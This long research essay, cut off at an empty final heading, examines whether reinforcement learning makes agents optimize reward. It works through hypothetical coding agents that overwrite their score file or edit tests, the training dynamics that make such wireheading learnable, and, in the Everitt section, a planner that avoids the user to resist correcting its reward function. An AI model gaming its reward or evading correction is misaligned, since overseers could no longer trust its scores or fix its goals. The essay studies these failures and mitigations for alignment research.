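Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. These might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, the routine for taking out a wallet, and the habit of raising a slice to the mouth. None of them is about reward. If the person had also been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment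 would strengthen that thought too, which Turner calls a path to wireheading. Even then, he notes, it would also strengthen ordinary thoughts about the shop and the food.

Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot may later learn that if it pressed the button, this would reinforce button-pressing. But past rewards have strengthened its trash-related computations, and he sees no reason why these would lead it to seize the button.

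Turner also discusses the convergence theorems that guarantee an optimal policy under certain conditions. They cover methods such as value iteration, which keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to those that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would travel to the drug and take it. Turner replies that real agents will not explore as these guarantees require, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved something close to this about exhaustive exploration. They see this as a danger of asymptotically optimal agents, while Turner sees it as a reason to expect that real agents will not be optimal.

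Turner grants that training selects for high reward but denies that we can infer from this alone what the resulting policy optimizes. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. This reply works where reward and reaching the goal always coincide. They don't in the coding example, because overwriting earns 1 and honest work earns 0.8. Once both behaviours appear in training, the update favours overwriting.

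Turner accepts that consequence. He writes that if a robot happened to press its reward button early in training, credit assignment would make it more likely to press the button again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model the effects of pressing it. His conclusion is also conditional, in that he thinks wireheading was never a high-probability problem without a specific story about why training would make reward-acquiring thoughts central to the agent's decisions. He still finds selection-level reasoning useful for generating possible failures, which one can then check for plausibility against the mechanics of training.

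Turner has since narrowed the essay twice. The original version said that agents that do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because credit assignment would have no reward-oriented computations to reinforce. In November 2022 he replaced this with the weaker claim that an agent becomes a reward optimizer most directly if it already makes decisions for the sake of reward, explaining that policy-gradient methods do not in general only reinforce existing computations. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn without a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

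That restriction removes much of the apparent contradiction with Gao. Gao's conclusion is about sufficiently powerful algorithms of any kind, and Turner allows that some algorithm might train agents that optimize reward. They still disagree about which of these cases is more informative about the systems people will build.

The essay's title can also confuse readers because it leaves unclear whose optimization target is meant. Turner recounts challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a workshop over a slide that Turner thought contained the mistake the essay describes. A commenter suggested that Bengio was describing what training searches for, while Turner was describing what the trained policy tries to do. Turner disagreed, saying that Bengio had claimed trained policies would by default maximize reward outside the situations they were trained in, though he later seemed to retreat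 from this claim.

### The replies from Christiano and Ngo

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on the essay that gradient descent will not find optimal policies. But he thought that for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to select for choosing actions this way over time. He argued that if one policy scores better than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the better-scoring one, even if training sometimes gets stuck.

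He also denied that this depends on exploring unusual actions. Unless developers take extraordinary care, reward and task completion differ slightly even in ordinary episodes. Suppose that in 10% of episodes the coding agent works honestly but also considers which cases the tests are likely to cover, and that this raises its reward from 0.8 to 0.85. The policy's average reward is then 0.805, and the push toward thinking about the tests is 0.1 × 0.045 = 0.0045. The push toward overwriting, at a frequency of one in a million, is about 0.0000002, which is some 23,000 times smaller even though overwriting has the larger advantage.

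Turner replied that Christiano had given a reason to expect an outcome but not the causal chain that would produce it. When training rewards an agent for finding the exit of a maze, the update has to make it move toward exits and not into walls, so the network must learn features of the maze. Turner saw no similar reason for the network to learn features that track the value in a reward register. He also said that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader, and that his claim was mostly about exploration and the agent's influence on its own training.

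The maze reply is convincing where reaching the exit fully determines the reward. It is less convincing for the coding agent, since a network that represents what the tests check can get more reward than one that does not. Another commenter similarly thought Turner's picture was plausible if reward matches the intended task almost perfectly except when the agent seizes control of the reward entirely, but less plausible if the agent can nearly always do slightly better by working out what its evaluators will reward. This argument supports reward-seeking more directly than wireheading, because an agent that learns to anticipate the tests has received no feedback about the score file.

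Christiano's other challenge concerned GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. He asked how gradient descent got from statistical associations between words to anything involving their meanings if training can only build on what a network already does. Turner pointed out that this kind of training supplies an exact gradient toward the desired output, which reinforcement learning does not. But he later conceded that his emphasis on reinforcing earlier computations had been imprecise or wrong for reasons like this one, and revised the essay. The concession matters for the objection to Gao because gradient descent can build new computations, so a network with no thoughts about reward at the start of training may still have them at the end. Turner has since acknowledged that pretraining on text can supply such thoughts before reinforcement learning begins.

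Richard Ngo had made a similar point to Turner's in earlier work. *AGI safety from first principles* said that an objective function shapes an agent through the samples drawn from it during training, and that researchers should worry less about the extreme optima of objective functions, because these will not come up in training and would probably involve tampering. But Ngo thought that Turner had stated the point far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed. He also objected to Turner's advice to stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximize and concentrate instead on building good cognition in the agent. Ngo argued that improving the reward function is a very good way to build such cognition, and that developers have few others.

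Turner replied that he had little idea how to improve a reward function. A change is an improvement only to the extent that it leads to better cognition, and he did not know what cognition different rewards produce. He agreed with the passage from Ngo's earlier work but thought it too mild to correct the errors he saw.

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* objected that the paper had already made the essay's basic point, and said he had long told people not to expect wireheading unless the option is present in the training environment. Turner thought the paper obscured the point by calling reward an "objective". Neither disputed that updates depend on the behaviour that occurs in training.

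### How an update changes actions the policy never took

The derivation shows that an update contains no information about the reward for an untaken action, but the update can still change that action's probability. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many actions in many situations, so an update that changes the probability of one action usually changes the probabilities of others.

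Suppose the algorithm updates on an action *a* with advantage *A*, using a small step size *η*. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another action *b* changes by

*η* × *A* × [∇log π(*b*) · ∇log π(*a*)].

The term in brackets is a dot product that measures how much the two actions depend on the same weights in the same direction. If it is positive, rewarding *a* makes *b* more probable, even if the policy has never tried *b*. If it is negative, *b* becomes less probable. The reward for *b* does not appear in the formula.

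Suppose a coding agent faces two kinds of task. In the first, the test files are in its folder, and it edits them 10% of the time. In the second, it can write to the score file, and it overwrites its score once in a million episodes. In both, tampering gets a reward of 1 and honest work gets 0.8. Suppose also that in each kind of task, the log-odds of tampering (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of honest work) is the sum of a weight specific to that kind of task and a weight shared by both. An update that reinforces test editing then raises the weight specific to the first kind of task and the shared weight equally.

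When the probability of test editing has risen from 10% to 99.9%, its odds have grown by a factor of about 9,000. The shared weight accounts for half of the increase in log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of overwriting by about 95. This raises the probability of overwriting from one in a million to about one in 10,500, even though no episode has included overwriting. If the shared weight had accounted for the whole increase, the probability would be about one in 110.

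This increase doesn't depend on the reward for overwriting. It would be the same if overwriting earned 0, until the agent tried it and the algorithm corrected the mistake. If developers penalized test editing, the shared weight would instead fall and overwriting would become even rarer. Researchers have to measure how much two such behaviours share in a real network.

Turner's essay allows for this kind of spread. In a footnote, he describes how someone who already runs away from wolves, then sees a bear and becomes afraid, can learn to run from large furry animals in general, because learning is easier when it follows concepts one already has. A commenter made a similar point with the pizza example. Enjoying a Hawaiian pizza at Domino's on a Saturday at 6 pm reinforces going there on Saturdays at 6 pm, but it surely also reinforces more general behaviours that include this one. For an agent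 that knows how it could wirehead, the commenter suggested, sufficiently general behaviours of this sort might eventually include wireheading.

Christiano described the most general behaviour of this kind, which is choosing whatever action one expects to be rewarded. A coding agent could learn it from thousands of episodes in which it anticipated the tests and never touched the score file. If it then learned that it could write to the file and expected no penalty, it would overwrite its score at the first opportunity. That would meet the commenter's condition, and ordinary reinforcement would then strengthen the behaviour. But the same episodes might instead teach the agent narrower habits about tests, which would give it no reason to open the score file. The policy gradient alone does not determine which of these the network learns.

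## How rare an action can be and still be learned

A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so "the policy never tries overwriting" can only mean that it is unlikely to do so during training. If the coding agent overwrites its score with probability *p* in each episode, the chance that it does so at least once in *N* episodes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 10% in 100,000 episodes, 63% in a million and 95% in three million.

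Trying an action once is rarely enough to learn it, because a single update usually changes the policy only slightly. The objection to Gao's argument therefore depends on how many episodes pass before a rare action becomes the policy's usual choice.

### The wait with two actions

Suppose the agent either works honestly for a reward of 0.8 or overwrites its score for a reward of 1, and let *p* be the probability of overwriting. The average reward is 0.8 + 0.2*p*, so overwriting has an advantage of 0.2(1 − *p*) and honest work one of −0.2*p*. The exact softmax policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the score of overwriting rises at the rate 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), the score of honest work falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 0.4*p*(1 − *p*). The probability *p* changes at *p*(1 − *p*) times the rate of the gap, which gives

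d*p*/d*t* = 0.4*p*²(1 − *p*)².

Time *t* is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The square appears because rarity slows learning in two ways. Updates to a rare action's score are small, and a given increase in that score adds little to a probability near 0.

Integrating from a starting probability *p*₀ to one half gives the waiting time

*T* = 2.5 × [1/*p*₀ − 1/(1 − *p*₀) + 2 ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀)].

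When *p*₀ is small, the first term dominates and *T* is about 2.5/*p*₀. The last column below gives the expected number of overwriting episodes on the way, if the algorithm plays one episode per update.

| Starting probability | Time to reach one half | Updates at step size 0.1 | Overwriting episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270 | 2,700 | 140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 255 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million | 370 |

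An action that starts out 10,000 times rarer needs fewer than three times as many tries to be learned. Nearly all of the extra learning time is time between tries.

The change is also abrupt. If the probability starts at one in a million, it takes half of the wait to double. A developer who inspected the policy after 20 million of the 25 million updates would find it overwriting about once in 200,000 episodes.

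The wait also depends on how much more reward the agent gets from overwriting than from honest work. If the difference is *g*, the wait is about 1/(2*gp*₀). It grows from 2.5/*p*₀ to 50/*p*₀ if the reward for honest work rises to 0.99, and shrinks to 0.5/*p*₀ if the task is too hard for the agent to do honestly at all.

### Why the exact gradient always gets there

The formula gives a finite wait however small *p*₀ is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves that the same holds with any number of options. The proof is for a mixture of fixed policies with softmax weights, but it applies equally to single actions.

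Let *z* be an option's score, *r* its reward, *J* the average reward, and *Z* the sum of e^*z* over all options. The proof uses *v* = e^−*z*, which is large for improbable options. Since *z* changes at the rate (e^*z*/*Z*)(*r* − *J*), *v* changes at the rate −(*r* − *J*)/*Z*, which no longer has the option's own probability as a factor. The difference between two options' *v* therefore changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards, and for honest work and overwriting it grows at the rate 0.2/*Z*.

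The *v* of overwriting can never rise, because the average reward cannot exceed the best reward. So if the difference grows without limit, the *v* of honest work must go to infinity and its probability to 0. Barzdukas and colleagues prove by contradiction that *Z* does not grow fast enough to make the difference level off. If the difference did level off, every *v* would settle at some limit, and those that settled at 0 could approach it no faster than 1/*t*. *Z* would then grow at most in proportion to *t*. But the integral of 1/*t* over all time is infinite, so the difference would not level off.

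The proof doesn't bound how long learning takes. An earlier paper, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), does. It shows that after *t* updates, the shortfall from the best reward is at most a constant divided by *t*. The constant is proportional to 1/*c*², where *c* is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. If that action is ever very rare, the bound is so loose that it is almost useless for predicting a real training run.

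Mei and colleagues also examine a common remedy, entropy regularization, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its probabilities spread out. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the coding agent's best policy overwrites 88% of the time, and at *p*₀ = one in a million the initial push toward overwriting is about eight times stronger than without the bonus. The agent therefore learns to overwrite sooner, but the push is still proportional to a tiny probability.

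For tasks with many situations, the convergence proof by Mei and colleagues also assumes that training can start from every situation. They construct a task in which leaving out one starting situation makes training settle on a worse policy.

Learning can take extremely long even when training covers every situation. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which the number of updates needed is at least the number of situations raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent must plan, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes such delays to the probability of the best action coming close to 0. These are worst cases, built to be hard, but they show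 that a method that eventually converges can take too long to do so in practice.

### Honest work first, overwriting later

The wait is much longer when the policy can also fail, which the two-action calculation leaves out. Mei and colleagues ran the exact gradient on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst action started at 94% probability in both runs. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal within 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

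The coding agent is in the less favourable position if it half knows how to do the task and hardly ever overwrites. If the half-trained agent starts with probabilities of *h* = 0.6 for honest work, *f* = 0.4 for failure and one in a million for overwriting, overwriting becomes less likely at first. As long as it is too rare to affect the average reward, its probability is proportional to √(*hf*). By the time the probability of failure has fallen to one in 10,000, that of overwriting has fallen to about one in 49 million.

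The probability of overwriting recovers only once failure has become even rarer than overwriting. An approximate solution of the same equations puts the low point near seven in a trillion and the total wait at about 0.8/*p*₀², which is 800 billion time units instead of 2.5 million. For an agent that starts out overwriting 1% of the time, the wait is about 8,000 time units instead of 270.

In 2026, the research group Geodesic simulated a case with the same rewards. Its toy model can attempt the task faithfully for an average reward of 0.8, use a hack that always earns 1, or fail. With exact gradients, the policy moved towards the hack when the faithful and hacking solutions started out equally likely. When the hack started out rarer, the policy learned the faithful solution first. Geodesic notes that the gradient then pushes the policy towards the hack, because little else is left to improve,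 and suggests that readers lengthen such a run to see the policy turn sharply away from the faithful solution.

When Geodesic estimated the gradient from small samples instead, runs from the same starting point ended in very different places. Some runs happened to sample the hack early and learned it, even from starting points where the exact gradient had stayed with the faithful solution for the whole run. Geodesic stresses that these simulations, which involve one task and a handful of numbers in place of a network, do not prove that language models behave this way. But they show why an honest policy partway through training is weak evidence about where longer training would lead.

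### What sampling changes

A real algorithm estimates the gradient from batches of episodes, and by chance many batches in a row may contain no overwriting. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in one-step tasks, plain policy gradient with any constant step size still converges to the best action with probability 1, so such a run cannot permanently prevent the policy from learning to overwrite if that is the best action.

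Plain policy gradient is slow to rule out an action. Suppose the agent has only worked honestly so far and the algorithm subtracts no baseline. Each honest episode then lowers *p*, the probability of overwriting, but by a proportion that shrinks along with *p*. As a result, *p* falls no faster than about 1/*t* after *t* episodes. The expected number of future tries therefore grows without limit, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the agent is certain to overwrite again at some point. The proof assumes a finite number of actions, no two of which have the same average reward. It doesn't limit how long this takes, so a training run can easily end first.

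This certainty doesn't hold for faster algorithms. Natural policy gradient rescales the update so that an action's rarity doesn't hold it back. With exact gradients, the equation for the coding agent becomes d*p*/d*t* = 0.2*p*(1 − *p*), and the wait is about 5 ln(1/*p*₀). The wait is 23 time units if the action starts at a probability of one in 100, and 69 if it starts at one in a million, where the plain gradient takes 2.5 million.

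*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that sampling reverses the comparison. At a step size of 0.1 and without a baseline, each honest episode now cuts the odds of overwriting by about 8%, however small they are. If the agent starts with a 1% chance of overwriting, its chances over an endless run of honest episodes add up to only about 0.13, so there is roughly an 88% chance that it never overwrites. If it overwrites in the first episode, that single update raises the probability from 1% to more than 99%.

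Mei and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general. If an algorithm has no information about which actions are better beyond its own samples, it can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/*t*. A faster algorithm has some chance of settling on a worse action or never settling. Their proofs assume positive rewards observed without noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that the choice of baseline can also make a policy commit early or keep exploring.

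Natural policy gradient is the prototype for PPO, so this trade-off affects what "powerful" means. An algorithm that learns faster from the actions it samples may be less likely to find a rare way of wireheading, because it settles on doing the task as intended before it has sampled the wireheading action.

### Counting successes in a puzzle world

These results concern policies with a few adjustable scores. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement for neural networks in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on games they had generated, so they knew how often each model would try the rare action before reinforcement learning began.

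In the game, the agent has to leave a room whose exit is behind one to three obstacles, each with two tools beside it. A locked chest, for instance, comes with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent cannot tell whether the key failed by chance or because the lock has changed. The probability that the lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. With one attempt left, the hammer is more likely to work than the key if this probability is above 44%, so the agent should switch after two failures. It gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the room within a few moves and 0 otherwise.

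The models first learned from 9 million games played by scripted players. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how many of these players switched in time, so that the switch after two failures ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, an on-policy algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If every attempt in a group wins or every attempt fails, all advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

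When the switch started with a probability of one in 23, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. At one in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. In these runs, training cut the switch's probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept winning most games.

The game has nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Success on other rules had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

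Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would learn the switch by computing, before training, the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt has probability *q* of doing so, a group of *n* attempts succeeds in this sense with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Summing this probability over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. In a curve fitted to 400 runs, about 10 expected successful groups corresponded to a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 to a 50% chance, and 80 to a 90% chance.

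The count explains some otherwise puzzling results:

- With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch in groups of 4, but only one of ten in groups of 256. A second winner in the same group adds little.
- Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one in ten to all ten, because each repeat forms a new group.
- At one in 232, where no run had learned the switch, 15 of 20 runs did so with four or eight times the budget. The count predicted 15.1.

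If the switch were ten times rarer again, the count implies that a 50% chance of success would take about 40 times the original budget. Splitting a budget into restarts from the original model made success less likely, because each restart discarded any progress the run had made.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with twelve changes to the training recipe, including the optimizer, the learning rate and model sizes from 1.3 to 85 million parameters. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor each time, but the number needed changed. Lower learning rates, for example, raised it two- or threefold. The figure of 35 is therefore specific to this game and recipe. They tested only GRPO and one kind of decision. They could not repeat the experiment on OLMo-3-7B, a larger pretrained model, because it did not play whole games reliably enough.

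A policy might need more successes to learn to overwrite a score than to learn to switch tools. After the key has failed twice, the hammer works more often than another try with the key, whereas overwriting competes with honest work that already succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose honest attempts earn either 1 or 0, and one attempt in a group of four overwrites its score. In about half of such groups, the other three attempts all succeed, so every attempt earns 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Switching tools also follows the same pattern across dozens of rules, so success on any of them helps with the rest. A coding agent may be rewarded for fewer actions that resemble overwriting.

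### When trying the better action does not help

So far, each action has had a fixed average reward. In a neural network, an action's reward also depends on how well the network can carry it out, which depends on what it has practised. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a worse policy stable even when the algorithm has the exact average reward that every action currently earns.

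Their simplest example uses superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting some overlap. An agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and must then reproduce the values of whichever two of three features are active. It can store only two features without overlap. Branch S never presents features 1 and 2 together, so an agent that always chooses S does best by storing both along the same direction. Branch E often presents them together, and an agent that stores them this way then confuses them.

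In one version, S earns 0 and E earns −0.5 with this storage. E would earn 0.5 if the agent switched to it and adapted its storage, but the algorithm compares what the branches earn now, and E is currently worse. Shi and colleagues prove that if E's advantage after adaptation is less than 1, as it is here, an agent that starts out choosing E 38% of the time or less ends up abandoning it. Requiring the agent to keep visiting E in a small share of episodes doesn't remove the trap, because errors in those episodes have little effect on training. With fixed rewards, the agent eventually learns to choose the better branch from any starting probability above 0.

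The effect also appeared in small neural networks trained with PPO. Of 100 runs that started with a low preference for E, only 4 ended up favouring it, while all 100 that started with a high preference did. When the networks had more capacity, every run favoured E. Shi and colleagues prove that keeping enough stored experience of the better action in the training data can remove the trap, but their proofs cover specific mathematical models. Related changes to training improved results on some public tasks, though the experiments do not establish that superposition was the cause there.

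A one-line command that writes a 1 to a file takes no practice, so a trap of this kind is unlikely to protect the coding agent's score. Such a trap matters more for wireheading that takes skill, such as disabling an inspection without anyone noticing. An agent trained on honest programming might try that occasionally, do it badly and lose reward, and each failed attempt would make the next one less likely.

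### "Sufficiently powerful" as budget times probability

For a very rare action, a group of attempts almost never contains two successes, so the expected number of successful groups is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that one attempt succeeds. An on-policy algorithm is then sufficiently powerful to find a given way of wireheading when

*N* × *p*₀ > *K*,

where *N* is the number of attempts the training budget allows, *p*₀ is the starting policy's probability of succeeding at it, and *K* is the number of successes the algorithm needs. Purely for illustration, take *K* = 35 from the puzzle world. An agent that overwrites its score once in a million episodes then needs about 35 million attempts for even odds.

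Wireheading is much harder to learn when it takes several unusual steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being tried and only the complete sequence brings extra reward. One step then takes 3,500 attempts, three steps take 35 million, and six take 35 trillion. Training that easily discovers the score file may therefore never discover a plan to seize the machine that stores the scores.

The product is only a first estimate, because *p*₀ changes during training. It falls while honest work replaces failure, as in the three-action case, and rises if the algorithm reinforces a related behavior. In the earlier example, learning to edit tests raised the probability of overwriting from one in a million to one in 10,500, which would reduce the required number of attempts from 35 million to about 370,000.

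Gao used "powerful" to describe the algorithm, not the policy. For on-policy methods, the two can't be separated this way because *p*₀ is a property of the policy. Making the starting model a thousand times more likely to open the score file raises the product as much as a thousandfold increase in the training budget.

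## Learning algorithms that use more than the actions actually taken

Multiplying the training budget by the probability of success makes sense only for on-policy algorithms. Gao said a reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't have to work by observing its current policy and adjusting it. As an extreme case, he imagined a giant neural network, with a powerful model of the world, that chooses which policies to run to gain as much information as possible from each run.

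Suppose such an algorithm has data from a thousand pass-or-fail episodes in which the coding agent worked honestly. One more honest episode would yield about 0.0007 bits about how often honest work passes. If the algorithm gives overwriting only a 1% chance of working, trying it once would yield about 0.08 bits, over a hundred times as much. The algorithm would therefore run a policy that overwrites, even if the current policy never would.

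A weaker form of the commenter's condition still holds, because the algorithm has to run the overwriting policy to get feedback on it. But whether the algorithm runs that policy no longer depends on the actions the current policy tends to take. Gao's extreme algorithm is hypothetical. Existing algorithms resemble it only partly, and in different ways, and some of them make wireheading less likely.

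### Gwern's objection

Gwern, a writer on machine learning, argued that Turner's thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, which includes neither humans nor language models. Turner had by then limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern thinks the thesis fails even for those methods, because a policy they train can itself be a learner.

His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one. But if the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and goes through many swaps during training, then after a new swap it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching to the right one, even though its weights stay fixed.

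Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time, the bad one 20%, and the levers swap once in a thousand pulls. A Bayesian reasoner would then need about five failures in a row to conclude that a swap was more likely than not. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so four in a row put the odds of a swap at about 1 to 3, and a fifth raises them to about 1.4 to 1.

REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the network it trained acts as if it had one and follows the reward. A coding agent that sees its earlier scores could learn to do the same. If it then overwrote its score once by accident, it might keep doing so for the rest of the session without any weight updates. The waiting times for rare actions would not apply, because they are measured in updates.

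Gwern also accepts that a model-based algorithm may learn something that does not optimize reward. Planning takes a lot of computation, so developers may train a less compute-intensive network to copy the planner's choices, and the copy may have learned only habits. A reader concluded from this that reward is sometimes the optimization target and sometimes not. The examples support that conclusion, but not Gwern's stronger claim that language models do optimize reward.

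### Q-learning with random exploration

Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate toward

*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the new situation, *γ* is the discount on future reward, and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. The step need not come from the current policy. A record of an older policy or another program will do, so Q-learning can learn to overwrite from a log in which some other agent did it.

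It can also learn from very few tries. The learning rate for an estimate is often set to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of times the algorithm has updated that estimate. The first overwriting episode then sets the estimate for overwriting to 1. The estimate for honest work is about 0.8, so the algorithm immediately prefers overwriting. The plain policy gradient needed about 140 tries when overwriting started at a probability of one in 100.

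Without a helpful log, the agent has to come across the action by chance. Most implementations choose the action with the highest estimate and occasionally pick one at random. With four actions and a 10% exploration rate, each of the other three actions has a 2.5% chance (0.1/4) of being chosen. If overwriting takes one action, the agent tries it about once in 40 episodes. Unlike in the policy gradient, this probability does not shrink as honest work improves.

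If overwriting takes ten specific choices in a row, none of which the agent currently rates highest, and each has a probability of 0.025, the chance of making all ten in one episode is 0.025¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶. An agent that played a million episodes per second would take more than 300 years on average to do it. Rewards for partial progress would shorten that time, and a network that generalizes from similar situations might too. With random exploration alone, Q-learning easily finds short ways of wireheading but has almost no chance of finding long ones.

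### A planner that predicts the stored score

A model-based algorithm uses a model of the world to predict the consequences of actions before the agent takes them. Suppose the coding agent's model has learned from ordinary work that a write command changes a file, and that the reward equals the number in the score file. The model can then predict a reward of 1 for overwriting. If it assigns probability *c* to the plan working and predicts a reward of 0 otherwise, the agent prefers overwriting to honest work when *c* is above 0.8. This can happen the first time the agent considers the plan, before the algorithm has had any episode of overwriting to reinforce.

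The ten-step sequence also becomes easy to find. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, and a computer could check them all in simulation. Longer plans need a more selective search, but it does not depend on random actions in the real environment either.

Ring and Orseau's agent with the delusion box is an idealized planner of this kind. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the button in the rat experiments, but only for agents that have a reward signal.

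A planner can choose to wirehead without first doing so by accident, provided its model is good enough. If *c* is 0.5, the planner does the task as intended and may never learn that overwriting would have succeeded. A planner that also values information, like Gao's, would test whether overwriting works.

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* describes an agent that can predict, without having tried a wireheading action, that it would bring a very strong real reward. The agent may still keep choosing whatever its own internal model scores highest. Its actions depend on which quantity its search maximizes, so even an accurate prediction of the reward need not affect them.

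### A planner that uses its present reward function

Everitt and colleagues describe a planner that uses the same predictions as a standard planner but evaluates them with its present reward function. Let *S*ₜ be the predicted state of the world at time *t*, and *R*ₜ the reward function that will be in force then. A standard planner maximizes the sum of *R*ₜ(*S*ₜ). At time *k*, the planner they describe maximizes the sum of *R*ₖ(*S*ₜ) instead. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

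Suppose the coding agent's present reward function runs a set of tests on the program in its folder. The agent considers leaving its program broken and rewriting the tests so that every program passes. This future would score 1 under the rewritten tests, but it scores 0 under today's tests, while honest work scores 0.8. Overwriting the stored score gains nothing either, because the planner does not look at the predicted score. A commenter on Gao's post had this kind of model-based agent in mind.

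Such an agent may still resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function changes to the intended one if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also stand on certain tiles to change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An optimal standard agent uses these tiles to make both rewarding and collects both.

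An agent that plans using its present reward function may take into account that a corrected function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because a future spent on diamonds is worse by its present reward function. If it instead plans as if it would follow the present function forever, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds once it has received the correction.

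Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans in the second way has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the score it gives a state must not depend on which reward function is in force there. The first assumption fails if, for example, people can inspect the agent's reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent. For the agent that foresees its own later behaviour, they also assume that the reward function gives no information about how the world will respond to actions. Under these three assumptions, that agent's only possible instrumental goal concerning the function is to preserve it.

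None of this protects against false inputs, such as a faked test log. A comment on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* recommends defining reward over the latent variables of the agent's model, which are its internal estimates of the world's state. The coding agent's model would then need a variable that tracks whether the program works.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a filter for standard algorithms such as Q-learning. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the experience and the other without it. It then scores both policies with the learner's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

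The experiments covered four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary learners exploited flaws in the reward, while learners with the filter performed the intended task about as well as learners trained on the true reward. The filter depends on some initial experience free of hacking. In one grid world, 300 training steps on a version without the flaw were enough in every run, but without any such steps the filter made no difference.

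Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the score is always within *ε* of true performance, the filter rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2*ε*. Suppose an honest coding agent has a true performance of 0.8, and learning from one overwriting episode would make it always overwrite, which would lower its true performance to 0. The filter then rejects the episode whenever *ε* is below 0.4.

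One of their grid worlds confirms the weakness about inputs. The agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked in this world only because the researchers gave it a model of the tomatoes' true state. They also warn that the filter fails if the learner's reward model already rewards the hack.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

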